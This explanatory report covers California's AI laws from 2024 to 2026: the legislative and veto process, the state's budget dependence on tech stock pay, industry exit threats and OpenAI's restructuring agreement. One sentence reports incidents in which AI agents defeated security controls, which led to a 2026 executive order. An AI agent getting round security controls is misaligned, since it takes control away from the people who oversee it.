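# California's Technology Industry and Its AI Laws: Economic Dependence, Lobbying and Safety

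## How California makes technology law, and how influence over it can be tested

California is home to most of the leading AI companies, and since 2024 it has passed more law on AI than the US Congress has. According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state. Their employees pay a growing share of California's income tax. The companies lobby on the bills that would regulate them, and some spend on elections. Critics infer that the state's AI laws are weaker and pass later than they otherwise would. Newsom answers in the same order that growth and sensible safety rules are "fully compatible".

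Either side could be right about some bills and wrong about others. Judging a particular bill takes some knowledge of how a bill becomes law in California, because much of the bargaining over the text happens at a few stages that outsiders can barely see.

### Who takes part

The Legislature has two houses, an Assembly of 80 members and a Senate of 40, both with large Democratic majorities. The governor signs or vetoes the bills they pass. The Democratic governor, Newsom, finished his last scheduled session in 2026. Johnson (2026) writes in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom is expected to run for president. The attorney general enforces many of the resulting laws in court. The California Privacy Protection Agency writes binding rules on personal data and on automated decision systems (software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, such as hiring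 or firing).

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobby in their own names. Trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce lobby for many firms, including some that only use AI. Unions, led by the California Federation of Labor Unions, often "sponsor" bills, which in Sacramento means proposing a bill to a legislator and organising support for it. Safety groups such as Encode have also sponsored bills on the most capable models.

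The companies don't always agree. In September 2026, Newsom signed two AI auditing bills that OpenAI had supported and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, had opposed, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A claim that "industry" got what it wanted should therefore specify which companies did.

### From committee to the floor

A legislator introduces a bill, and under California State Assembly rules no committee may hear it until the 31st day after its introduction. The leaders of each house send it to one or more policy committees. Before a hearing, staff write an analysis that typically lists the organisations for and against the bill, according to the California Energy Commission's guide to the process. These lists are among the better public evidence of what each organisation wanted.

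The bill then goes to the appropriations committee, which estimates what it would cost the state. A bill above a certain cost generally goes onto the suspense file, a list of bills that the committee considers together and passes, amends or stops with little debate. The California Budget Center's *How California Policies Are Made* puts the threshold at $150,000 in the Assembly and between $50,000 and $150,000 in the Senate, depending on which state fund would pay. These are small sums for a state government, and a bill that gives an agency substantial work can easily exceed them.

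SB 951, which requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, took this route. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) shows that it went onto the Senate's file on 4 May 2026 by seven votes to none, on a list of 155 Senate bills. Later that month the two committees announced their decisions, killing 90 of 332 bills in the Senate and 169 of 637 in the Assembly, according to CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom that covers state government. SB 951 survived, and Newsom signed it in September.

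The committee chairs typically don't explain why one bill advances and another dies. Sabalow wrote in *California Lawmakers Quietly Sideline Bills in Secretive Suspense Process* that for most bills, only lobbyists, lawmakers, a handful of staff and the governor's policy team will know exactly why. In 2022, a bill on social media addiction that Meta had sent lobbyists to fight cleared the Assembly and a Senate policy committee, then died on the suspense file without a vote or public explanation, according to the Sacramento Bee's *California lawmakers use secretive process to kill would-be laws*. Defenders of the procedure call it an efficient way to screen hundreds of bills for cost. It does serve that purpose, but it also lets people hide other reasons for killing a bill. The governor can use it too. LAist reported that Democratic lawmakers had accused Newsom's administration of inflating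 cost estimates to kill health bills it disliked. The administration insisted that its estimates were accurate.

Committees also rewrite bills at this stage. The results sheet for 13 August from the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) describes such changes in a single line. A bill on employment training, for instance, passes "as amended to limit the scope". The sheet does not identify who requested the changes. In the same round, a bill against monopolies came off the file without its private right of action, which would have let injured people sue instead of leaving enforcement to the state. KALW's *'Suspense files' on chopping block in Sacramento* (2026) reported that business groups were campaigning against the bill at the time.

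Most bills need a simple majority on the floor, which is 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. The second house then repeats the whole process, and if it amends the bill, the first house must vote again to accept the changes. Much of this work happens at the end of August in even-numbered years, when the two-year session closes, and in mid-September in odd-numbered years. Members can still replace a bill's entire text in those weeks, a practice known as "gut and amend", but Proposition 54 of 2016 requires the final version to be public for 72 hours before the vote. In 2026 legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day, 31 August, according to *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a review of the session by the law firm WilmerHale.

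A law's start date can also change after the law passes. A 2025 law, AB 853, delayed the start of the state's AI Transparency Act from January to August 2026.

### The governor's decision

The governor normally has 12 days to act on a bill. He has 30 days for those that arrive at the end of session, usually about 750, according to *CA Legislative Explainer* by the Sacramento lobbyist Micheli (2024). A bill he neither signs nor vetoes becomes law. If he vetoes a bill, he gives his reasons in a veto message. Companies, unions and legislators all lobby him during those 30 days, but he need not mention any of them in the message.

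The Legislature can override a veto within 60 days by a two-thirds vote of each house. CalMatters (2024) found that about 90% of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed with more than two-thirds support. Lawmakers overrode none of those vetoes. They last overrode the veto of a bill in July 1979, and of a single budget item in February 1980, according to *Data on California Veto Overrides* (Micheli, 2024). Attempts are also rare, though Republicans forced an override vote on a state parks bill in January 2012 and lost, according to *Republicans fail in rare attempt to override governor's veto* (Los Angeles Times, 2012).

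For decades before 2012, Democrats would have needed Republican votes to override a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Politics* (2021). They have mostly held two-thirds of both houses since then, so a shortage of votes no longer explains why overrides are rare. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, told CalMatters that the reasons were party loyalty and self-protection. Members have reason to protect themselves because the same governor will rule on every other bill they write. John Pérez, a former Assembly Speaker, blamed term limits for moving power to the governor. In NSPR's *Will California Lawmakers Ever Again Override A Veto?* (2015), he called the override a "legislative muscle" that can atrophy. Timing probably also makes overrides less likely, because most vetoes arrive after members have gone home.

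A company that has lost in both houses needs to persuade only the governor to veto the bill. The veto also makes a lopsided floor vote weak evidence of what legislators want, since they can vote for a popular bill while expecting the governor to stop it.

### The main AI bills, 2024 to 2026

The bills below recur throughout the debate. Those labelled "SB" began in the Senate and those labelled "AB" in the Assembly. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models, which California law defines mainly by the computing power used to train it. A companion chatbot is an AI system designed to sustain a personal relationship with its user. An independent verification organisation is an outside body, certified by the state, that reviews AI models and systems for safety risks. The outcomes for 2024 come from KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*, those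 for 2025 from Williams and Tobin-Miyaji's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (2025), and those for 2026 from the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), WilmerHale and Xinhua.

| Year | Bill | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 1047 | Safety duties for developers of frontier models | Veto, September |
| 2024 | AB 2930 | Discrimination by automated decision systems | Died in the Legislature, August |
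| 2024 | AB 3211 | Labels on AI-generated content | Died in the Legislature, August |
| 2025 | SB 53 | Safety protocols and incident reports for frontier models | Law, September |
| 2025 | SB 243 | Safeguards for companion chatbots | Law, October |
| 2025 | AB 1064 | Limits on companion chatbots for children | Veto, October |
| 2025 | SB 7 | Automated decision systems at work | Veto, October |
| 2026 | SB 813 | Independent verification organisations | Law, September |
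| 2026 | AB 1405 | Registry of AI auditors | Law, September |
| 2026 | SB 1119 | Child safety audits of companion chatbots | Law, September |
| 2026 | SB 947 | Human review of automated firing and discipline | Law, September |
| 2026 | SB 951 | Notice of layoffs caused by AI | Law, September |

Newsom has shifted from vetoes toward signatures, but by less than a list of prominent bills suggests. The list omits two union-backed AI bills on health care that he vetoed in 2026, and any bills that failed in committee with little notice.

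### Theories of business power

Political scientists divide business power into two kinds. Instrumental power comes from deliberate acts such as lobbying, donating and hiring people with connections. Structural power is the influence a business has because officials need its investment, jobs and taxes, even if the business never asks for anything.

The classic account of structural power is Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977), which has a chapter on "the privileged position of business". Lindblom argues that in a market economy, managers decide where to build, whom to hire and how much to invest, but officials answer to voters for the results. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it can't order the company to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Officials therefore learn to anticipate what business needs, and they see its managers more as people doing an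 indispensable public job than as another interest group. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies this argument to the German state of Brandenburg, where a social democratic government dealt with Elon Musk over a Tesla factory.

Newsom's own words occasionally come close to Lindblom's reasoning. In 2025 he vetoed AB 93, a bill on disclosing data centres' water use. In the veto message, as quoted by Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, he called California "the global epicenter of the technology sector" and was reluctant to impose rigid reporting duties without understanding their full impact on businesses. This is decent evidence of structural power, though a veto message is also a public justification and may not give the real motive.

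Still, economic dependence doesn't determine policy. In the summer of 2024 Newsom cited the 32 leading AI companies while saying he wanted to protect the state's lead, and that autumn he vetoed SB 1047. In September 2026 he issued an order that tightened safety rules and cited the same figure in it as proof that regulation had done no harm. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) that structural power makes officials worry about investment but doesn't determine which policy they choose. They also argued that it affects states more than a national government, because companies can move to another state.

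Regulatory capture is a stronger charge. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. A few firms with a lot at stake will organise more readily than millions of voters who each have little at stake. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) holds that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology moves fast, the companies know more than their regulators, and a few of them hold most of the resources. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds technology companies "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. If that's right, capture in California is more likely to weaken or prevent rules than to produce ones that keep competitors out.

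Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought scholars alleged regulatory capture too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they asked anyone alleging it to provide a defensible account of what the public interest required, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. The first requirement is the hardest to meet for AI safety. Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 disagreed about whether it served the public interest, so proof that lobbying helped to defeat it would not by itself prove capture.

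Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) adds a prediction about when business wins. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers mostly got what they wanted while voters weren't paying attention. Politicians gain little from mastering a technical subject that voters ignore, so they defer to the people who know it, who tend to work for the companies. Once the subject becomes a public quarrel, expertise and access are worth less. The suspense file is about as quiet as politics gets, and children's use of chatbots is a loud subject. SB 1047 fits badly: it drew national attention, and the governor vetoed it anyway. (One reply would be that the attention came from politicians and the technology world more than from ordinary voters.)

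Companies also have reason to care about California's laws wherever they are based, because its market is so large. David Vogel, in *Trading Up* (1995), described how carmakers met California's strict emission limits to keep selling there, and how other governments then raised their own standards. He called this the "California effect". Reason Foundation's *Examining California’s new tech-related laws* similarly observes that the size of the market often makes compliance with Californian technology law a national default. This partly undercuts structural power, because a company that moves its headquarters to Texas takes jobs and tax revenue with it but generally still has to obey California's rules on products it sells in California. It also raises the stakes of every bill, so companies have reason to spend more to change one. California also copies other states. Tobey, Carr and Atleson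 (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, trace a Californian bill on AI therapy to Illinois and one on synthetic performers in advertising to New York.

### Four tests of influence

Four questions, put to each bill, help to separate documented influence from coincidence:

1. Text: did the bill change to match a company's request?
2. Timing: did the change follow the request?
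3. Rival explanations: does another explanation fit as well?
4. Changed conditions: did the outcome change when conditions changed?

The text test works best when the request was specific. If a company's letter proposes deleting one clause and the next version lacks it, that is some evidence of influence, whereas a request to "narrow the bill" would match almost any amendment. Refused requests matter too, because a company that gets two of the ten changes it asks for has a different kind of power from one that gets nine. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee used a version of this method on federal agencies in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They compared public comments with the rules that followed and found that business comments influenced the rules more than other comments did.

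Lobbying has to come before a decision to influence it, but that timing alone is weak evidence of influence. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan blamed the failure of AB 1064, the stricter of the two 2025 chatbot bills, on lobbyists whom social media companies hired in the last week of session. Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) found that Google's and Meta's spending jumped in the second half of 2025, and that both companies listed the bill among those they worked on. But the governor's veto message gave a different reason, that the bill was broad enough to amount to a ban on chatbots for minors, and he could have believed that without any lobbying. The spending totals can't settle whether lobbying led to the veto, because they don't show what the companies asked for or who listened.

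Other explanations to check include cost, legal risk, duplication of existing rules and the governor's own convictions. When Newsom vetoed SB 7, for example, he cited the privacy agency's new regulations on automated decisions, which did partly overlap with the bill.

The text and timing tests can't detect structural power, because it works without companies having to request anything. The best evidence for it is a change in conditions, ideally one that leaves the industry's economic weight the same. Events in September 2026 came close to this. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that after a series of incidents in which AI agents defeated security controls, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The state hadn't become any less dependent on AI companies since the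 veto, so dependence can't be the whole explanation for it. However, an order to agencies is milder than the statute he rejected, so dependence may still explain part of the veto.

Several conditions usually change at once. Newsom vetoed SB 7 in 2025 and signed its successor, SB 947, in 2026. Between the two decisions, the text changed and unions told him that their support for a presidential run would depend on bills like this one, which looks like instrumental power on labour's side.

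## What technology companies contribute to the state budget

Structural power depends on what officials stand to lose, which for California's budget is mostly personal income tax. This tax accounts for $152 billion of the state's $244 billion in general revenue in fiscal year 2025–26, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Appendix 3 Multiyear Revenue Outlook*, from May 2026. Corporation tax, paid by companies in every industry, comes to only $45 billion. The office, which is the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, has estimated since 2023 how much of the income tax comes from technology companies' shares.

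### From share price to tax payment

Large technology companies pay many of their employees partly in stock, commonly through restricted stock units. Each unit is a promise of one share, which the company delivers after the employee has worked for a set time. This delivery is called vesting, and it often happens monthly or quarterly. The Legislative Analyst's Office explains that vested shares count as ordinary income, valued at the share price on the day they vest. The employer must withhold state and federal tax on that income, and typically sells some of the employee's new shares to get the cash.

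Stock pay withholding is the state income tax that employers deduct when employees receive shares or exercise stock options as pay. If 1,000 of an engineer's stock units vest when the share price is $200, the engineer has earned $200,000, and if the employer withholds a tenth of that for the state, California receives $20,000. At a share price of $300, California would receive $30,000 for the same work.

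An employee who keeps the shares after they vest owes nothing more until selling them, and then pays tax on the capital gain, which is the increase in price since vesting. Founders and early investors got their shares cheaply, so most of their tax is on capital gains, and they owe it for whichever years they choose to sell in. California taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages.

Employees of private companies usually can't sell their shares freely, so many of these companies make stock units vest only after going public. Tax on years of stock pay then falls due at once. Anthropic's share offering added about $1 billion of one-time withholding in November 2026, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026). Total withholding that month was 42% higher than in the previous November, but a shift in holiday timing accounted for another $1.6 billion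 of the increase. Without those two effects, growth was about 8%.

Other offerings may bring in less tax than the state hopes. *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives three reasons: some companies now let stock units vest before going public, some arrange for employees to sell shares early, and wealthy shareholders borrow against their shares instead of selling them. The first two mostly bring the tax forward, so the state has already collected part of it in earlier budgets. Borrowing can postpone the tax indefinitely.

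### Why the revenue is volatile

California's income tax is steeply progressive. Income above $1 million is taxed at 13.3%, the highest state rate in the country, according to Capitol Weekly's *Newsom betting big on AI*. The richest 1% pay nearly half of all state income tax, as Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025) reported. Their incomes depend much more than most people's on bonuses, stock and capital gains, so a change in share prices affects the state's revenue far more than it affects the average Californian's pay. In 2022 the state had a record surplus of $97.5 billion. CalMatters reported that an estimated deficit of $56 billion followed over the next two fiscal years.

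In November 2026, voters made the 10% to 12% tax rates on top earners permanent, according to Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*. The argument for these rates is that people with the most income should pay the largest share, which doesn't depend on whether the revenue is stable. But unstable revenue means the state needs large reserves, and it has been drawing on them during a boom.

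Capital gains in 2025 equalled 8% of Californians' personal income, according to the California Department of Finance's *May Revision — 2026-27*, the governor's revised budget. They had reached that level in only three other periods in 30 years: the dot-com boom, the housing bubble of the mid-2000s and the pandemic surge. Markets fell by at least 20% after each of these periods.

### Growth in stock pay withholding

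In November 2023 the Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that stock pay at California's technology companies supplied about 6% of state income tax withholding. Its estimate rose to 10% a year later and was still about 10% in December 2025, or roughly $10 billion a year. By December 2026 the estimate was 13%, or roughly $14 billion a year at ten large companies, and stock pay accounted for nearly 40% of the growth in withholding so far that year. Those ten companies don't include Anthropic, so the share will probably rise again.

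The $14 billion withheld by ten employers is 13% of all withholding. Withholding makes up about 70% of income tax, so they account for around 9% of income tax and about 6% of the state's general revenue, a large share for so few employers.

These figures are estimates, and they aren't fully comparable. The office bases them on companies' financial reports and has to assume how many employees live in California and how the withheld tax is split between the state and federal governments. According to CalMatters, the 2025 estimate drew on 12 companies: Apple, Google, Nvidia, Broadcom, Meta, Intel, Cisco, AMD, Intuit, PayPal, Applied Materials and Qualcomm. A drop from 12 companies to ten would, if anything, understate the growth since then.

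A single company can noticeably affect monthly tax withholding. Withholding in March 2026 was 12% higher than a year earlier, and the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy & Taxes Blog* (2026) attributed part of the increase to stock payouts at Broadcom, a chip company whose share price had risen 60% in a year. Withholding on 19 March was $1.5 billion, the largest single-day total on record.

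The series probably understates how much revenue follows the stock market. In late 2025, withholding on everything except this stock pay was growing by about 8% a year, while employment was flat and total pay was up only about 2%. The Legislative Analyst's Office could not explain the gap but suspected the stock market. It had seen the reverse at the end of 2022, when quarterly withholding fell by nearly $3 billion from a year earlier as share prices slumped. Stock units accounted for only a small part of that drop.

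### The dispute over the 2026–27 budget

In November 2025, *The 2026-27 Budget* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2025) put the deficit at almost $18 billion. In January 2026, Newsom's administration raised its three-year revenue forecast by $42 billion and projected a deficit of $2.9 billion.

The Legislative Analyst's Office and the administration both saw that tax collections were strong, but they treated the risk of a crash differently. The office lowered its revenue forecast as insurance against a crash, without predicting one, while the administration assumed that the recent gains would last through 2026–27. The administration's revenue estimate was therefore almost $30 billion higher, according to the office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026). Their deficit estimates differed by only about half as much, because the state constitution directs part of any extra revenue to schools, reserves and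 debt. The administration's higher forecast required about $13 billion more in spending, and the administration also expected a couple of billion dollars more in other costs.

The governor's forecast was somewhat cautious. The California Department of Finance's *Governor's Budget Summary — 2026-27* assumed that growth in capital gains would slow from 2026 and that revenue would gradually return to its long-run trend. The administration chose not to budget for a downturn like that of 2022, though it published an estimate that one lasting throughout 2026 could leave revenue $25 billion to $30 billion short, according to CWDA's *State Budget Update #1*, a briefing from the association of county welfare directors.

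By May, the governor's finance department had added another $16.5 billion to its revenue forecast, $13.6 billion of it from income tax. The Legislative Analyst's Office raised its own forecast to $25 billion above the governor's January figure and called the administration's new estimates reasonable. In August it found revenue still in line with the enacted budget. It continued to warn of a speculative bubble, and one good year doesn't show that the risk was small.

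| Date | Forecaster | Next budget | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Legislative Analyst's Office | $18 billion deficit | About $35 billion a year |
| January 2026 | Governor | $2.9 billion deficit | $22–27 billion a year |
| May 2026 | Governor | Balanced, with the help of reserves | About $10 billion a year |
| November 2026 | Legislative Analyst's Office | $2 billion deficit | About $15 billion a year; over $30 billion after a crash |

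Newsom's last budget spent much of the windfall. Yu reported that it relied largely on AI revenue to delay major cuts to health services, especially for undocumented immigrants. Those cuts take effect in 2027 unless the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, finds other money. The budget also contained $5.7 billion of new discretionary spending, though the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) found that 87% of it was one-time. Health coverage is much harder to withdraw than one-time spending when revenue falls, so funding it with AI revenue gives a governor a concrete reason to worry about share prices.

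*The 2027-28 Budget* (Legislative Analyst's Office, November 2026) reported that the boom appeared to be slowing. It projected a deficit of only $2 billion for 2027–28, but also a structural gap in later years even without a crash. Legislative Analyst Gabe Petek told Yu that to close a gap of $15 billion a year, the state would have to scrap essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20 or pass a new tax bigger than the existing one on top earners.

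The Legislative Analyst's Office bases its fear of a crash on past downturns. In March 2026 it found that small, short ones did little lasting damage to income tax revenue, but major ones cut it by 30% for three years. Based on the office's May forecast for 2026–27, a 30% cut would be about $44 billion a year. Revenue also takes time to fall, because people pay tax on past earnings. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Want something to worry about?* (2026) pointed to that lag after the dot-com bust, and to the long wait before revenue recovered.

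Dan Ives, a technology analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, was less worried about a bust. He told CalMatters that the market reminded him more of 1996 than of 1999 or 2000, the last years of the dot-com boom, and that the build-out of AI had years to run.

### What a 40% fall in share prices would cost

A simple example shows how much of this exposure comes directly from stock pay. Suppose shares in the ten companies fall by 40%, and the same number of stock units vest as before. Withholding on them falls in proportion:

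$$\$14\text{ billion} \times 0.40 = \$5.6\text{ billion a year}$$

This assumes the fall is equal across the companies and lasts all year, that they keep the same employees in California, and that they withhold at the same rate. The loss might shrink over time, because companies often set a grant in dollars and then convert it into units, so new grants after a crash would contain more units. But layoffs would make the loss larger.

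A loss of $5.6 billion is nearly three times the $2 billion deficit projected for 2027–28, and more than a third of the $15 billion projected for later years. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, required funding for schools and community colleges falls by about 40 cents for each dollar of lost revenue. Their funding would therefore fall by around $2.2 billion, and the remaining $3.4 billion would increase the 2027–28 deficit from $2 billion to $5.4 billion. This somewhat overstates the change, because the office's forecast already allows for some weakness in the market.

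The loss is small compared with the $44 billion the state would lose if income tax revenue fell by 30%. In a crash, most of the lost revenue would be tax on capital gains, bonuses and other income that follows the market. California's budget depends much more on the stock market as a whole than on the payrolls of ten companies, and an AI law could affect most of that market only indirectly.

### From revenue to regulation

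In January 2026 the Assembly Budget Committee credited the state's soaring revenue to California's "dominance" of AI technology. Kaitlyn Harger, an economist at Chamber of Progress, a think tank funded by technology companies, told CalMatters that California's "social safety net depends on a healthy tech industry". She and others conclude from this dependence that the state should avoid overregulating AI. Her premise is fair, but the CalMatters article gives no estimate of what any particular bill would cost.

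The budget figures measure the state's exposure to share prices, so they can't be used alone to estimate how a safety bill would affect revenue. A bill would reduce the tax withheld on pay in shares only if it lowered share prices or the number of people paid in shares in California. A 1% fall in share prices at the ten companies would cost the state about $140 million a year in withholding. The five largest Californian technology companies were worth $15 trillion in December 2025, so a 1% fall would reduce their value by about $150 billion. The cost of writing safety protocols or hiring auditors is very unlikely to cause a fall that large. Investors might react more strongly to legal liability, a rule that delayed new models, or the prospect of other states copying the law.

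Frontier safety bills also don't regulate most of the companies in the estimates. Of the 12 in the 2025 estimate, only Google and Meta are among the main developers of frontier models. Most of the others make chips, devices or business software. Nvidia and Broadcom would lose sales if AI developers bought fewer chips, but a bill would hurt the two companies only if it substantially cut developers' spending.

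An event study could test the link more directly by checking whether the affected companies' shares moved more than the market on a day when a bill's prospects changed sharply, such as the day of a surprise veto. SB 1047 would be difficult to study this way because OpenAI and Anthropic were private in 2024 and had no daily share price, and other news that day could easily obscure any effect on Google's and Meta's shares. Anthropic's listing should make such studies easier for future bills.

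Growing dependence didn't stop Newsom from moving toward stricter AI laws: stock pay's share of withholding rose from about 10% to 13% between his veto of SB 1047 and the end of 2026. Newsom was also willing to raise taxes that technology companies would partly bear. In May 2026 he proposed a permanent limit on business tax credits and a sales tax on downloaded and remotely accessed software. The Legislative Analyst's Office reported that the administration expected the two to raise about $1.3 billion for the state's general budget in 2026–27 and twice that a year later. (Both would fall on other businesses too, and software buyers would probably pay much of the sales tax.)

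A state could also lose jobs, but the industry's position is weaker on this point. Information jobs in the Bay Area fell by 1.3% between September 2024 and August 2025, according to a business-backed institute cited by CalMatters. "Right now, on net, AI is not a job-gainer," said Jeff Bellisario, the institute's director. Another business group counted more than 130,000 high-technology jobs lost through early 2025, including manufacturing jobs. California's unemployment rate reached 5.6% in September 2025, the highest of any state. A legislator can see AI as both a source of tax revenue and a threat to constituents' work, which helps explain why bills on layoffs can advance during a boom.

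The boom may also have made regulation easier. A governor can sign a safety bill without much fear for the budget while revenue is beating forecasts, but after a crash the same bill might look like a risk to health coverage, even if its effect on revenue were tiny. The laws of 2025 and 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how California would regulate AI companies in a downturn.

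## Threats to leave California, and the evidence on whether companies and founders go

Officials may worry about losing a technology company even if its managers never mention leaving. A company makes an exit threat when an executive or lobbyist tells a legislator, a regulator or the governor that jobs and investment will go elsewhere if a bill passes. This turns structural power into instrumental power, because the company is deliberately using the state's economic dependence to influence policy.

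Threatening to leave is easy, but a company that does leave will lose engineers who don't want to move, along with easy access to investors and to the staff of neighbouring firms. Officials know this, but they don't know how much the company thinks it would lose. Suppose a company's employees pay $1 billion a year in state income tax, and the governor thinks there is a 2% chance that a bill would drive it out. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so even a governor who is almost sure the company is bluffing has some reason to hesitate. Voters would also notice the company leaving, but they would probably never know if a safety law had prevented an accident.

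A company can also keep its headquarters in California and open its next office in another state. This costs much less than leaving, and officials can rarely tell whether a law caused it, because nobody can observe where the company would otherwise have hired.

### The warnings of 2024 and 2025

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener to warn that Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" (Michigan Public, 2024). Kwon was predicting that other people would leave more than threatening that OpenAI would. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested.

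Technology companies were blunter a year later. *State Yields on AI Laws* (Wong, 2025), a Los Angeles Times article, reported that they had told California's politicians to back down from restrictive AI regulation or they would leave, and had let policymakers know that other states wanted their investment and jobs. One target was AB 1064, the stricter of the year's two chatbot bills. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported warnings that the bill would encourage companies to expand outside California and even move their headquarters. Speakers had made a similar argument to the California Privacy Protection Agency about its AI rules, according to Maclachlan in the Daily Journal. A representative of the advocacy group TechEquity replied that the industry was using the same tactics in the Legislature.

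Activists told Wong that the tactic appeared to have worked, because politicians had weakened or dropped some of the safeguards. The evidence for this is fairly thin. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 after the warnings, but his stated reason was that the bill was too broad. The trade association TechNet also campaigned for a veto with public advertisements about innovation and schooling, so even if the industry did persuade him, the threats to leave may not have been the reason. He signed SB 53 and the milder chatbot bill within weeks of that veto, so any effect the threats had was selective.

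### What a company escapes by moving

"Leaving California" can mean several things, which differ a lot in what the state loses and which rules stop applying.

| Kind of exit | What California loses | What the company or founder escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters moves, most staff stay | Some executives' income tax, and prestige | Very little |
| Staff move | Income tax on their pay and stock | California employment law for those staff |
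| Company withdraws a product | Californians' access to the product | California's rules on that product |
| Founder moves home | Most of the founder's income tax | Taxes that depend on living in California |

Moving a headquarters out of California doesn't save a company much corporation tax. Since Proposition 39 of 2012, the state has taxed most companies that operate in several states according to the share of their sales made in California, wherever their offices are. The state collects much more from employees' income tax, so it should worry most about staff moving.

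Whether an AI safety rule applies depends mostly on the model or the product. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its stricter duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the lawyer Jeffrey Glassman. A California State Assembly analysis also describes the developers covered by the computing power they use. Neither threshold depends on where a developer is based, so a company that moved from San Francisco to Austin would still meet both. A court might require some connection to California before applying the law to a developer elsewhere, but a company with millions of Californian users would have one. An older California law on disclosing training data explicitly covers AI systems made available to Californians, according to the summary on CalMatters' bill tracker.

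A company would have to stop serving Californians, not just move its headquarters, to escape most duties in the state's AI safety laws. The R Street Institute's *Newsom Backtracks on AI Rules*, which is critical of the state's approach, puts that market at nearly 40 million people. The Los Angeles Times article said the companies are sensitive to Californian rules because so many of them have their headquarters in the state and must obey its laws. That is true of employment law, and probably of SB 53's whistleblower protections, which concern people who work in California.

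A company that relocated because of a safety law would also lose influence in Sacramento, because officials would have fewer local jobs to worry about when they wrote the next law. The threat to leave is therefore much weaker against safety rules than against taxes on residents. It still has some force if a company wants to move anyway or fears that California will later add taxes and employment rules.

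### OpenAI's restructuring

The best-documented case of a company discussing leaving California is OpenAI's, which concerned charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit arm to raise money. Johnson and Sumagaysay reported in *OpenAI Just Cut a Deal With California* that it had pledged its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to developing AI that benefits humanity. When it sought to restructure so that investors could own ordinary shares, it needed to satisfy California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who protects charitable assets for the public. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, but Bonta's authority covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also reviewed the plan.

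By January 2025 Bonta was asking how OpenAI would transfer assets out of its charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). In May, chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and attributed the change to talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general, Fortune (2025) reported.

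In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the restructuring. The company had $19 billion of funding that depended on the new structure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. A spokesperson said OpenAI had no concrete plans to move. The next month Altman called Bonta, who had been ready to sue, and said he wanted OpenAI to stay in California and would neither leave nor sue if Bonta blocked the plan, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a later Journal report. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, also called Bonta to emphasise that OpenAI was still in the city.

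Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the agreement on 27 October 2025. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI accepted these terms, among others:

- The nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the new for-profit company, for as long as it holds a special class of stock.
- On safety and security, the for-profit's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
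- A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair can't sit on the for-profit's board.
- Senior staff meet the attorney general's office at least quarterly.
- Both headquarters stay in California, and the nonprofit gives 21 days' written notice before agreeing to move either one.

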